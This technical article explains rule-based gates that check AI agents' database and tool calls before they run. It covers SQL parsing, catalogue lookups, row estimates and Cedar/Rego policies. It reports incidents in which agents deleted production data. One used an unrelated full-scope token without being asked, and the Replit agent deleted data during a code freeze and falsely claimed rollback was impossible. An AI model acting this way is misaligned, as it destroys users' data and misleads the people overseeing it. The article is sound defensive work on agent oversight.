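# Rule-based gates on destructive actions by AI agents: policy engines, unparsed statements and human approval

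## What does a gate do that an instruction cannot?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by repeatedly taking an action, reading the result and picking the next action. The model produces only text, so to act it emits a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with named arguments. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function. An agent that looks after a database may have just one tool, say `run_sql`, whose only argument is the text of a database statement. The agent can use that tool to count yesterday's orders or to erase all of them.

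A gate is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides, before each tool call runs, whether to allow it. A rule-based gate applies rules that people wrote in advance, so identical calls in identical circumstances get identical answers. A gate is useful because an agent's tools determine what it can invoke, but something else has to determine what it is allowed to do, as the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out.

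### Statements, and what makes one destructive

Most business databases accept SQL, a language for data that sits in tables of rows and columns. Its statements fall into a few kinds.

| Kind | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = 42;` | Returns one customer's name and changes nothing |
| Insert | `INSERT INTO customers (id, name) VALUES (43, 'Ada');` | Adds a row |
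| Update | `UPDATE customers SET city = 'Oslo' WHERE id = 42;` | Overwrites one customer's city |
| Delete | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 42;` | Removes one row |
| Schema change | `DROP TABLE customers;` | Removes the table itself, with every row in it |

The schema is the structure of the database, meaning its tables and their columns. The `WHERE` clause determines which rows a statement applies to.

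A destructive action removes or overwrites data or resources and is hard or impossible to undo. The kind of statement is only a rough guide to whether an action is destructive. Without its `WHERE` clause, the update above would change every customer's city to Oslo and leave no record of the previous values, but a `DROP` of a scratch table that the agent made five minutes ago does no harm. The extent of the change also matters, since the same kind of statement can affect one row or two million.

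Whether a statement can be undone also matters, and that depends mostly on the circumstances in which it runs. Many databases let a program group statements into a transaction and cancel the whole group at any point before committing it. After the commit, the old data can be recovered only if a copy exists in a backup or snapshot, or if the provider still retains the data during a grace period.

Whether the user asked for a deletion also matters. A huge, permanent deletion can be exactly what the user wanted, and a small one that nobody requested is still a fault even when a backup restores the data. Software has trouble checking this because the answer is in the conversation between user and agent, not in the statement.

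### Three deletions

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held live customer data. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

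The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It needed an API token, a string that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over the whole account. The agent then deleted the volume with a single API call and no confirmation step, in nine seconds by Crane's account. The volume held the production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could still find was three months old.

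*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab for the provider, Railway, confirms that the token had the widest scope available and that a deletion through the API took effect at once, whereas the same deletion through the dashboard waited 48 hours and the customer could cancel it. Crane wrote that Railway offered no scoped tokens, but Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project. Both may be right, since those tokens are limited in where they work, and Crane also complained that no token was limited in which operations it could perform.

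Early coverage reported a permanent loss. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that the months of data since the old backup were gone, and Techzine wrote that recent data could not be fully recovered. Both match what Crane had written on 25 April, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane announced on the Sunday that the data was back, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that his team had restored it within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". The later accounts are more credible because they come from both parties, and Crane, who had already contacted lawyers, had no motive to flatter his provider. Only the two companies have vouched for how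 complete the recovery was, which is perhaps why Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says "apparently in full". The rental companies still spent a weekend working without their recent bookings.

Crane reports that his project rules and Cursor's system prompt, the standing text that a vendor puts before every conversation, both contained safety rules. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote a much-quoted confession listing the rules it had broken, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reprints. The confession is weak evidence about why the agent acted, since a model asked for a confession will tend to write one. It is still useful because the rule it quotes forbids destructive *git* commands (git is a version-control tool for code) and, read literally, does not mention storage volumes.

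In an earlier case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the development platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database during a declared freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, and the app's development and production versions shared one database. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin wrote on 18 July, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

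At DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, an AI agent deleted the production database while a person was watching. On 26 February 2026, the agent, Claude Code, was changing a website's infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud resources according to a state file listing what exists. Alexey Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he wanted the agent to remove only some duplicates it had just created. The agent unpacked an old state file that also listed the live course platform, then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`. That looked logical to him, and he let the agent proceed. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

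In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), who went on to measure such mistakes across database engines, see two things in common among the three cases: the agent's instructions did not stop it, and a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data. The point about recovery holds in all three, though luck played a large part, since neither Crane nor Grigorev knew at the time that the copy they recovered from existed. The point about instructions needs a qualification for DataTalks.Club, where human approval failed at least as much as the instructions did, because a person saw the command before it ran and misjudged it.

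### A gate and its neighbours

The model reads an instruction in the prompt together with everything else in its context, including file contents and error messages. The instruction makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but no program checks the resulting tool call against it, so it cannot guarantee that a particular action won't happen. Crane concluded from his own case that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Instructions can still be useful because they can convey purposes that nobody could write as a rule. Three incidents also can't show how often instructions work, because cases where an agent obeys a code freeze don't make the news.

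Unlike an instruction, a database permission is enforced. The database rejects any statement that the agent's account has no right to run, whatever led the agent to propose it. Giving the account only the permissions its task needs is the principle of least privilege, and where the agent only has to read, a read-only account prevents deletions more reliably than any gate could. Permissions are less useful when the task includes some deleting. An ordinary permission to delete from the table `orders` allows the agent to delete one row or all of them, and the database will not hold a statement for human review. A gate can distinguish between the two deletions and hold the larger one for review. Permissions can also be issued incorrectly, as the PocketOS token was.

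A log read afterwards helps people repair damage and assign blame, but it comes too late to prevent a `DROP`. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks each request an agent's tools make to the operating system before the system executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect.

One call shows the sequence. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear test orders out of a shop's database.

1. The model emits a tool call: run `run_sql` with the statement `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test';`.
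2. The software around the model hands the call to the gate. The database has received nothing yet.
3. The gate works out the statement facts, meaning properties of the statement that rules can test: it is a delete, it concerns the table `orders`, and it would remove, say, 312 rows.
4. The policy engine, the part of the gate that evaluates the written rules, compares these facts with the rules and returns a verdict. The verdict is allow, deny or hold.
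5. On allow, the gate forwards the statement, the database runs it, and the result goes back to the model. On deny, the statement goes nowhere and the model receives a refusal, usually with the reason, so that it can try something else. On hold, the call waits until a person approves or rejects it.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes much the same path, in which the monitor builds a description of the action, queries the policy engine, and either releases or withholds the action. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) writes this as a formula. Let *s* be the current state of the system and *t* the proposed tool call. The monitor suspends the call and projects the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). A policy Π then maps *s′* to Allow or Block. If the result is Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. If it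 is Block, the monitor discards the projection and the state remains *s*. If *s* includes a count of rows deleted so far in the session, a rule can stop an agent from emptying a table in a hundred small steps that are each harmless on their own.

### When a gate can be relied on

The idea is much older than language models. In 1972 a panel studied how the US Air Force might let people with different security clearances share one computer, assuming that some user would be malicious and able to write programs. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data or to another program against a list of what its user may do. The report set three conditions for the monitor, and a current US government control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, still requires one that is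 "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing".

**Every call passes through the gate.** Anderson reasoned that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard as the monitor. For an agent, the usual exemption is a second route to the data. A gate on `run_sql` protects little if the agent also has a command line and can find a database password on disk. In the PocketOS case, the destructive call went to the cloud provider's API, so a gate on SQL alone would never have received it. *Kairos* (2026) argues that monitors at the layer where software dispatches tool calls can check only the actions an agent declares, and that the monitor should sit lower, where all input and output must pass. Anderson thought a secure database query system was feasible on the machines of the day if, among other conditions,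 users had only the query facilities and could not do general programming. Many coding agents fail that condition because they can do general programming.

**The agent cannot alter it.** If the agent can edit the rule file, restart the gate with other settings or approve its own held calls, the gate is no more binding than an instruction. *Agenra* (2026) sets a usable boundary: the agent may request an execution but may not change the policy or issue approvals, and the monitor and its path to the tools need protection from modification.

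**It is small enough to check.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Anderson's cautionary example was GCOS III, an operating system that testers had already broken into several times. Its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. This condition favours using short written rules as the judge rather than a second language model. It is also the hardest of the three for a database gate to meet, because a gate that reads SQL needs a parser, and SQL parsers are large.

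A gate can meet all three conditions and still allow a disastrous action if its rules don't cover the case. *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy. A gate that applied the git rule from the PocketOS prompt would still have allowed the agent to delete the volume.

A gate may be unable to finish its check because it crashes, runs out of time, or receives a statement it cannot read. It fails closed if it then refuses the action and fails open if it lets the action run. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) holds that access should rest on permission rather than on the absence of a prohibition. This principle supports failing closed, since an unfinished check has not established permission. However, failing closed also stops legitimate work whenever the gate cannot finish a check. Failing open lets that work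 continue but removes the protection from the statements the gate was least able to interpret.

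## What can a gate learn about a statement before it runs?

The gate receives a proposed statement as a string of characters. Its rules can test only information from that string, from the database, or from what the surrounding software has recorded about the session. Further analysis or lookups provide better information, but each one takes time and makes the gate larger and harder to check.

Suppose an operations manager asks an agent to tidy up old orders in a shop's production database, and the agent proposes four statements during the session.

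| | Statement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';` | Counts the cancelled orders |
| B | `UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 1042;` | Cancels one order |
| C | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2024-01-01';` | Deletes every order from before 2024 |
| D | `DROP TABLE orders_backup;` | Removes a table that, going by its name, holds a copy of the orders |

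### Matching the text

The cheapest check searches the statement for telltale words. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system in which an agent drafts a plan, a verifier tests the plan against written rules, and a monitor then checks every tool call against the same rules. They wrote 98 rules for three benchmarks, and six of those concern databases. One of the six refuses any query containing `DROP TABLE`, `DROP DATABASE` or `TRUNCATE` (a command that empties a table). Another is meant to catch deletions that have no `WHERE` clause, and in essence it reads:

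`Contains(query, "DELETE") ⟹ Contains(query, "WHERE")`

`Contains` is a substring test, so it is true if the letters occur anywhere in the query. The rule guards against a forgotten `WHERE` clause, and a matching rule covers updates. The two rules pass A and B and refuse D. They also pass C, which contains both words and would delete about 180,000 orders.

The substring test goes wrong in both directions. This query only reads an audit log and counts the deletions recorded there:

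`SELECT action, COUNT(*) FROM audit_log GROUP BY action HAVING action = 'DELETE';`

The rule refuses it because it contains the letters `DELETE` and filters with `HAVING` rather than `WHERE`. The rule on `TRUNCATE` has the same trouble in MySQL, where `TRUNCATE()` is also a function that cuts decimals off a number. In the other direction, this statement satisfies the rule:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0;`

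If order numbers start at 1, the condition is true of every row and the statement empties the table. An agent could write it without ill intent, because programmers add conditions like this out of habit when a database client requires a `WHERE` clause. The printed formula also matches only capitals, although SQL accepts keywords in either case. Converting the query to one case before the test would fix that, but not the other two faults.

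He and colleagues report zero rule violations over 207 tasks. They count only breaches of their formulas as violations, so a run that emptied `orders` using the condition `id > 0` would count as clean. The tasks they took from the benchmark with the database rules involved terminals, files and documents, so they probably tested the SQL rules very little. Their paper is about planning, and the SQL rules are a minor part of it.

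*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) extends text matching to all of an agent's tools, using a gate with three stages.

1. It collects every string in the call's arguments, however deeply nested, down to 32 levels and up to 10,000 strings. If the call exceeds either limit, the gate has seen only part of it and flags it as suspicious.
2. It compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories. Seven patterns look for SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles text into a query to change what the query does. The others look for attempts to reach files outside a permitted folder, injected shell commands, injected prompts, sensitive files, data on its way out of the company, and personal data.
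3. It checks the call against written policies and returns a verdict: allow, block or pending (a hold).

The most reusable part of the design is that the gate flags a call when the scanner's depth limit truncates the input. Otherwise, an attacker could hide a harmful string below that limit and the scanner would report the call as clean. In the tests, the gate found strings at depths 9 and 20, and it flagged a call with a string at depth 50 because it could not read that far.

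Yuan and colleagues assembled 48 attacks from published techniques and earlier benchmarks, 11 of them SQL injections, and the gate blocked all 48. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 benign calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate SQL queries with an `OR` in the `WHERE` clause, which matches one of the injection patterns. It isn't clear how many of the 48 attacks the gate refused outright. According to the system description, high and critical risks go to a human reviewer, but in the worked examples the gate refuses critical calls. It may therefore have held some of the 48 for a reviewer who could have approved them.

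A suite that the designers chose can check that the patterns match the attacks they were written for and catch a later change that breaks one of them. It can't measure what share of new attacks the gate would stop, because the designers didn't draw the 48 attacks at random from those that agents will face. Even a random sample of that size would leave some doubt. A gate that misses 6% of attacks has about a one in twenty chance of stopping 48 in a row (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05). Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the suite is not exhaustive and that the gate may miss new variants.

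The 1.2% false alarm rate is an average over all kinds of benign call. These included `SELECT` queries, file reads, API requests and text processing, but the paper mentions no legitimate updates or deletions. The rate could be much higher for an agent that mostly writes database queries and often needs an `OR`.

Neither figure is much evidence of how a gate would handle statement C. The SQL patterns look for signs of tampering, such as a second statement attached to the first, and C has none. The three deletions in the previous section involved no attacker either. To stop C, the gate would need a policy like Yuan and colleagues' example, which refuses any query containing `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `DROP`, `ALTER`, `CREATE` or `TRUNCATE`. That policy would block cancelling one order as well as deleting 180,000. It suits only an agent that never needs to write to the database, and a read-only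 account already prevents such an agent from writing.

Text matching is fast. In a local deployment, the whole gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, according to Yuan and colleagues. A gate could therefore spend ten times as long on a deeper check and the user would hardly notice, which weakens the case for checking only text patterns.

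### Tokens and the syntax tree

A database parses its input rather than searching it for words. *Lexer & Parser*, a set of notes by ikouchiha47 on the database system PostgreSQL, describes how a lexer first groups the characters into tokens, such as keywords, names, numbers and operators, and a parser then assembles the tokens into a tree according to the grammar of SQL.

Splitting the statement into tokens is enough to avoid the false alarm on the audit log, because a lexer gives the quoted text `'DELETE'` a different type from the keyword `DELETE`. It also turns the column name `deleted_at` into a single name token. However, the lexer must follow the quoting rules of the SQL dialect that the database accepts. In PostgreSQL, for example, double quotes enclose a name, while in MySQL they normally enclose text.

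Tokens still form a flat list. A deletion can contain a nested query with a `WHERE` clause of its own, and a list of tokens doesn't show whether that clause limits the deletion or only the nested query. The syntax tree does, because each clause hangs from the part of the statement it belongs to. Here is the tree of statement C, with the node names simplified:

```
Delete
├── table: orders
└── where: LessThan
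    ├── left:  column created_at
    └── right: text '2024-01-01'
```

The gate reads the tree from the top down. The top node identifies the statement as a delete, and its `table` branch gives the target. The `where` branch shows that the deletion has a condition, and the nodes beneath it give the column being tested and the value it is tested against. If the top node had no `where` branch, the gate could determine that the statement deletes every row, even if the word "where" appeared elsewhere in the text.

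Such a tree can show which tables and columns a query uses, how it uses them, and whether required conditions are present, according to *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, documentation for HeimdaLLM, a tool that validates queries written by language models. A tree would also help with the six false alarms on `OR`, because it shows a difference that is hard to detect with a text pattern. An injected `OR` often has a branch that compares two constants and is therefore always true, whereas a legitimate one usually compares columns with values.

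*Access control for AI agents on Rails* describes a gate of this kind, which the software consultancy Evil Martians runs for the assistant in its internal staffing application. The gate lists the tables each query refers to by parsing the query with PgQuery "instead of fragile regular expressions" (text patterns). PgQuery follows PostgreSQL's grammar, but the application's database is SQLite, so the team restricts the assistant to a tested subset of SQL that both dialects share. This is a sensible way to handle the mismatch, though it rules out some valid queries.

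The main drawback of a parse tree is that it requires a parser, which has to interpret every statement the same way the database does. Parsers can fail or misread a statement. Even in a perfect tree, the deletion with `id > 0` looks like an ordinary limited deletion. A gate can detect a condition that compares only constants, but it can't tell from the statement that `id` is always positive, because that depends on the data.

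### What the catalogue adds

According to the PostgreSQL manual, the parser applies only fixed syntax rules to a statement's text and looks nothing up in the system catalogue, the database's record of its tables, columns, functions and rules. A later step uses the catalogue to work out which tables, functions and operators the statement refers to. Before that step, ikouchiha47 writes in *Query Lifecycle*, "Table names are just strings." The parser would produce the same tree for D if `orders_backup` did not exist.

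With the catalogue, a gate can check whether a name exists and whether it belongs to a table. Fujitsu's *Beyond the prompt*, a technical article about PostgreSQL 18, describes the database itself checking names and the user's permissions at this stage. For some statements, a gate can also use the catalogue to work out the maximum number of rows affected without counting them. If the catalogue lists `id` as the primary key of `orders`, no two orders share an `id`, so statement B can change at most one row.

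The catalogue matters most for effects that a correct syntax tree does not reveal. The main kinds are these:

| Mechanism | What the tree shows | What else can happen | Where a gate can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading delete | A deletion from `orders` | The database also deletes the rows of `order_items` that belong to those orders | The links between tables in the catalogue |
| Trigger, a procedure the database runs whenever a table changes | An update of `orders` | The trigger changes stock levels in another table | The catalogue's list of triggers and the code of each |
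| View, a stored query that behaves like a table | A deletion from `recent_orders` | The rows disappear from `orders` | The definition of the view |
| Function or stored procedure that writes | A `SELECT` that calls `archive_orders(2023)` | The function deletes the orders of 2023 | The code of the function |

These effects can be larger than the statement's direct effect. If each order in C has three items on average and the link between the tables cascades, C deletes about 540,000 rows from `order_items` as well as 180,000 from `orders`. For the function, even the kind of statement is misleading. The top node of its tree is a read, so a rule that lets all reads through would let it delete.

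*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) describes some of these gaps in a system built for privacy. The system tracks which columns went into a cached result, so that an agent in one department can't reuse figures built on data it isn't allowed to see. It extracts the columns with the SQL parser SQLGlot. When a query reads from a view, SQLGlot records the view's name but not the tables behind it, unless someone supplies the view's definition. It also can't identify the columns used inside a stored procedure or user-defined function. Extraction can also fail when a query has several layers of table aliases and nested queries, especially if the query asks for all columns and the parser has no catalogue in which to look them up.

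Sangaraju and Vissa's claim that the damage is limited to excessive blocking seems too optimistic for views. Their system fails closed, refusing a statement when extraction fails, but SQLGlot does not fail when it records a view under its own name, so nothing triggers the refusal. They acknowledge in the same discussion that a sensitive column behind a view can go unrecorded. Failing closed protects against this only if the gate looks up every name and treats any name it cannot trace to a table as unresolved.

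For the same reason, analyzing a query's text alone can't prevent all unsafe queries. Adding a trigger to `orders` can change what statement B does without changing its text. HeimdaLLM's documentation therefore goes too far in saying that static analysis (inspecting a query without running it) can in theory prevent all unsafe queries. The claim could be true of a gate that allows only tables and functions whose hidden effects people have already reviewed.

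Looking up triggers, links and views is routine, but analyzing code is harder. A stored procedure can assemble a statement from pieces of text while it runs, in which case you can't identify every table it might touch by reading its source. Sangaraju and Vissa suggest either inserting the procedure's code into the analysis or keeping a separate record of the columns each procedure uses. A gate on destructive actions could keep a similar list of functions that a person has found harmless. It can also have the database run statements that look like reads in a read-only transaction, which blocks ordinary writes to tables, even from inside a function.

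To use the catalogue, the gate needs a connection to the database and an account that can read the definitions, or else a copy of the catalogue, which may be out of date. Catalogue lookups in PostgreSQL also require a transaction, which is why, according to the manual, they are kept out of the parser. One name can refer to different tables depending on session settings, so the gate should resolve names under the settings that the statement will use.

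A gate can instead have the database compile the statement, then inspect the result. Evil Martians experimented with this in SQLite, whose `EXPLAIN` command prints the low-level program the database would run for a query. They used the output to find which tables the query would access. The experiment was part of a larger prototype that worked, but the team deleted most of it because it had become harder to audit than the rule it was supposed to protect.

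### How many rows?

The number of rows separates B from C better than anything in their text. Before it runs a statement, a database's planner chooses an efficient way to execute it, and for that it estimates how many rows each step will handle. In PostgreSQL, `EXPLAIN` followed by the statement prints this plan without running the statement. (`EXPLAIN ANALYZE` does run it, so a gate must never use that form on a deletion.)

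The planner works from statistics that the database gathers by sampling its tables. For a single condition, the estimate is the number of rows in the table, *N*, multiplied by the fraction that the condition is likely to match, called its selectivity, *s*:

estimated rows = *N* × *s*

If `orders` has 600,000 rows and the sample suggests that 30% date from before 2024, the estimate for C is 600,000 × 0.30 = 180,000 rows. For the deletion with `id > 0`, the estimate is roughly the whole table, which a gate could not learn from the text or the tree.

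Estimates can be badly wrong when the statistics are out of date or when two conditions are related. By default, PostgreSQL treats conditions on different columns as independent and multiplies their selectivities. Suppose the agent wanted to delete only the old orders that were also cancelled, and 10% of all orders were cancelled. The planner would estimate 600,000 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 18,000 rows. But if the shop stopped accepting cancellations at the end of 2023, all 60,000 cancelled orders are old, more than three times the estimate. A gate can also read the wrong number from the plan. Recent versions of PostgreSQL print 0 rows on the top line for an ordinary deletion, because it returns no rows to the user, and the useful estimate is on the line for the scan below.

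A count query gives an exact number. The gate keeps the condition of C and replaces the deletion with a count:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2024-01-01';`

Counting the rows a deletion would remove may require reading the whole table, which can take minutes on a large one and slow down other users. Rewriting the deletion as a count is easy here, but it needs care when a deletion involves several tables or when its condition calls a function that writes, since the count would call that function too. The count can also go out of date, because other users may add or remove orders before the deletion runs. A gate can guard against this by running the deletion in a transaction, comparing the number of rows deleted with the number it approved, and committing only if the two are close enough.

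Neither method covers the cascade into `order_items`, which needs a separate count. `DROP` has no row estimate because it removes a table without searching for rows, so for D the gate has to get the table's size from the catalogue or count its rows.

### Who is asking, and where

Whether a gate should allow a statement can depend on who is asking. Evil Martians' assistant originally accepted any single `SELECT` and rejected everything that wrote, which seemed safe until the company's peer reviews moved into the same database. An ordinary request on demonstration data then returned written feedback and scores. The assistant now shows employees only the review assignments in which they are the reviewer, without the feedback and scores. It can still use raw SQL on tables that are fully open to everyone, and a narrower tool handles the rest.

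To judge a deletion, a gate needs the same kind of fact, and it also needs to know the environment. C is routine in a test database that a script rebuilds every night. He and colleagues have a rule of this kind for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines and groups them into namespaces. The rule refuses a deletion if the namespace's name contains "prod", regardless of case. It depends on people's naming habits, so it would miss a production namespace called `live` and refuse a deletion in `products-test`. A label that an administrator attaches to the connection is more reliable, but it can still mislead if development and production share a database, as in the Replit case.

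A gate can also use earlier calls in the session as context, which it can check in its own log. Two of the database rules that He and colleagues wrote require the agent to look up a table's structure before it inserts or updates rows, and another requires it to list the available tables before it runs any query. Such a rule stops an agent that is guessing at the structure, but it cannot establish that the agent understood what it read.

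The task given to the agent is the hardest piece of context for a gate to use. The gate can store the manager's request, "tidy up old orders", with the statement, but a rule can't determine whether "old" meant before 2024 or whether "orders" was meant to include the backup table, though a person reviewing the call might be able to.

Any context a rule uses has to come from a source the agent cannot write to. If the agent fills in an argument called `environment`, a rule that tests that argument depends on the agent reporting it correctly. Yuan and colleagues guard against a similar problem, in which a dangerous call has a harmless label, by classifying calls primarily on the content of their arguments and giving less weight to words in the tool's name.

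### The four fact records

For each statement, the gate stores the information it has gathered in a record. In this example, the catalogue lists a trigger that copies every change in an order's status into `order_history`, and a cascading link from `orders` to `order_items`.

| Fact | Source | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Syntax tree | Read | Update | Delete | Drop table |
| Target | Tree and catalogue | `orders` | `orders` | `orders` | `orders_backup` |
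| Condition | Tree | `status = 'cancelled'` | `id = 1042` | `created_at` before 2024 | None |
| Rows changed in the target | Catalogue, planner or count | 0 | At most 1 | About 180,000 | All, about 590,000 |
| Effects elsewhere | Catalogue | None | One new row in `order_history` | About 540,000 rows deleted from `order_items` | None |
| Environment | Label on the connection | Production | Production | Production | Production |
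| Requested by | Session | Operations manager | Operations manager | Operations manager | Operations manager |
| Another copy of the data | Backup system | Not needed | Last night's backup | Last night's backup | Unknown |

The last entry for D is a missing fact, a property that the gate could not establish. The name `orders_backup` suggests that the table is a spare copy, but it may hold orders that someone has since deleted from the main table, and nobody has recorded whether the nightly backup includes it. The record therefore needs an "unknown" value, separate from "yes" and "no", so that a rule can treat a table with no confirmed backup differently from one that is known to be safe to lose.

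## How do rules turn facts into a verdict?

Once the gate has a fact record, the policy engine compares it with the rules. Most of these rules are declarative, meaning that each states a condition and the resulting verdict, and the engine works out how to check the condition. "Hold any deletion in production" is a declarative rule. A program that looked up the environment, branched on the result and called an approval service could have the same effect, but a reader would have to trace its steps to learn what it permits.

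A team could write such checks into the code of each tool or keep them in a separate rule file. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, a page of design notes for a general-purpose policy engine, argues for a separate file because the people responsible for a policy can then read, analyze and update it without rebuilding the software it governs. For example, a database administrator could lower a row limit without waiting for the next release of the agent. But anyone who can edit the file can change what the agent may do, so edits need at least as much review as code changes.

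### One rule in two languages

Cedar is a policy language developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A Cedar request has four parts: a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action applies to) and a context holding any other facts. Following the syntax in Cedar's documentation, the rule "no deletion in production without approval" looks like this:

```
@verdict("hold")
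forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete",
  resource
)
when { context.environment == "production" }
unless { context.approved };
```

- `@verdict("hold")` is an annotation, a label that Cedar ignores but other software can read.
- `forbid` is the effect of the policy. The alternative is `permit`.
- `principal` has no condition attached, so the policy applies to every agent and user.
- `action == Action::"delete"` limits the policy to deletions. The gate fills in the action from the syntax tree.
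- `resource` also has no condition, so the policy covers every table.
- The `when` line limits the policy to production.
- The `unless` line makes an exception for statements that a person has approved.

The `hold` annotation is needed because Cedar returns only Allow or Deny. According to Cedar's description of its authorization algorithm, the response also lists the policies that determined the result, so the gate can turn some denials into holds. If every policy behind a denial has the annotation, the gate holds the statement for a person to approve or reject. If any of them lacks it, the gate refuses the statement.

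After a person approves a deletion, the gate repeats the request with `approved` set to true, and the `forbid` policy no longer applies. The rule set also needs a `permit` policy for deletions, because an exception to a `forbid` policy does not itself grant permission. Without a `permit` policy, the gate will refuse the statement that the person has just approved.

Open Policy Agent uses a language called Rego. With the syntax in Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, the same rule is:

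```
package gate

hold contains "deletion in production needs approval" if {
  input.kind == "delete"
  input.environment == "production"
  not input.approved
}
```

The `package` line gives the rules a shared namespace. The next line starts a rule that adds a reason to a set named `hold` if every condition between the braces is true. The three conditions test the fact record, `input`, for the kind of statement, the environment and the absence of an approval. When several rules add to the same set, only one of them has to match for the set to contain a reason.

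If the gate leaves `approved` out of the record, the Rego rule still matches, but Cedar reports an error and skips the policy. A gate built on Cedar must therefore always supply the value.

### When several rules match

A statement can match both a rule that permits it and one that forbids it. In Cedar, `forbid` always overrides `permit`. If hold is added as a third verdict, the natural extension is for deny to outrank hold and hold to outrank allow. ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine*, the documentation of a library that wraps an agent's tools, describes this order. The engine collects every matching rule and applies the strictest verdict, even if a more permissive rule has a higher priority number.

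Rego has no fixed order of precedence, so the author writes one. If `deny` and `allow` are sets of reasons like `hold`, this is enough:

```
default verdict := "deny"

verdict := "deny" if {
  count(deny) > 0
} else := "hold" if {
  count(hold) > 0
} else := "allow" if {
  count(allow) > 0
}
```

The engine tries the branches from top to bottom and stops at the first one that is true. If none is true, it uses the verdict in the first line.

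Under this scheme, the order of the rules in the file does not matter. In many firewalls, the first matching rule decides, so moving a line can let through traffic that was previously blocked. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's verdicts do not depend on rule order. Prohibitions are also easy to review under strictest-wins, because no `permit` policy added later can override them. The disadvantage is that nobody can create an exception by adding a rule. To let an agent drop scratch tables in production, an administrator has to edit the rule that forbids dropping tables.

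One call may contain several statements separated by semicolons, and the whole call should get the strictest verdict among them. Ranking the verdicts allow < hold < deny, the calculation has two steps:

*v*(*s*) = the strictest verdict among the rules that match statement *s*, or the default if none match

*V* = the strictest of *v*(*s*₁), …, *v*(*s*ₙ)

The gate has to apply the default to each statement before it combines the results. Suppose a call contains a read, which a rule permits, and a statement that no rule mentions. If the gate pools the matching rules for the whole call, the only match is the permission, so it allows both. If it evaluates each statement separately, the second gets the default, and a default of deny stops the call. A Cedar request has only one action and one resource, so the gate should send a separate request for each statement and each table it affects.

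Refusing the whole call has little downside, because the agent can resubmit the harmless statements on their own. Running only the permitted statements could leave the data in a state nobody intended.

### When no rule matches

Consider a gate with four rules:

1. Permit reads.
2. Permit updates that have a `WHERE` clause and touch at most 100 rows.
3. Hold deletions in production.
4. Forbid `DROP` and `TRUNCATE` in production.

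The gate denies everything else. Statement A counts cancelled orders, so rule 1 allows it. Statement B changes one order, and its trigger adds one row to `order_history`, so rule 2 allows it, well within its limit. Statement C deletes about 180,000 orders in production, so rule 3 holds it. Statement D drops a table in production, so rule 4 denies it.

If the default is allow instead, none of these four verdicts changes, because each statement matches a rule. The default affects only statements that the author did not think of:

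| Statement | Matching rule | Default of deny | Default of allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, count the cancelled orders | 1 | Allow | Allow |
| B, cancel order 1042 | 2 | Allow | Allow |
| C, delete orders from before 2024 | 3 | Hold | Hold |
| D, drop `orders_backup` | 4 | Deny | Deny |
| `UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled';` | None | Deny | Allow |
| `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN created_at;` | None | Deny | Allow |
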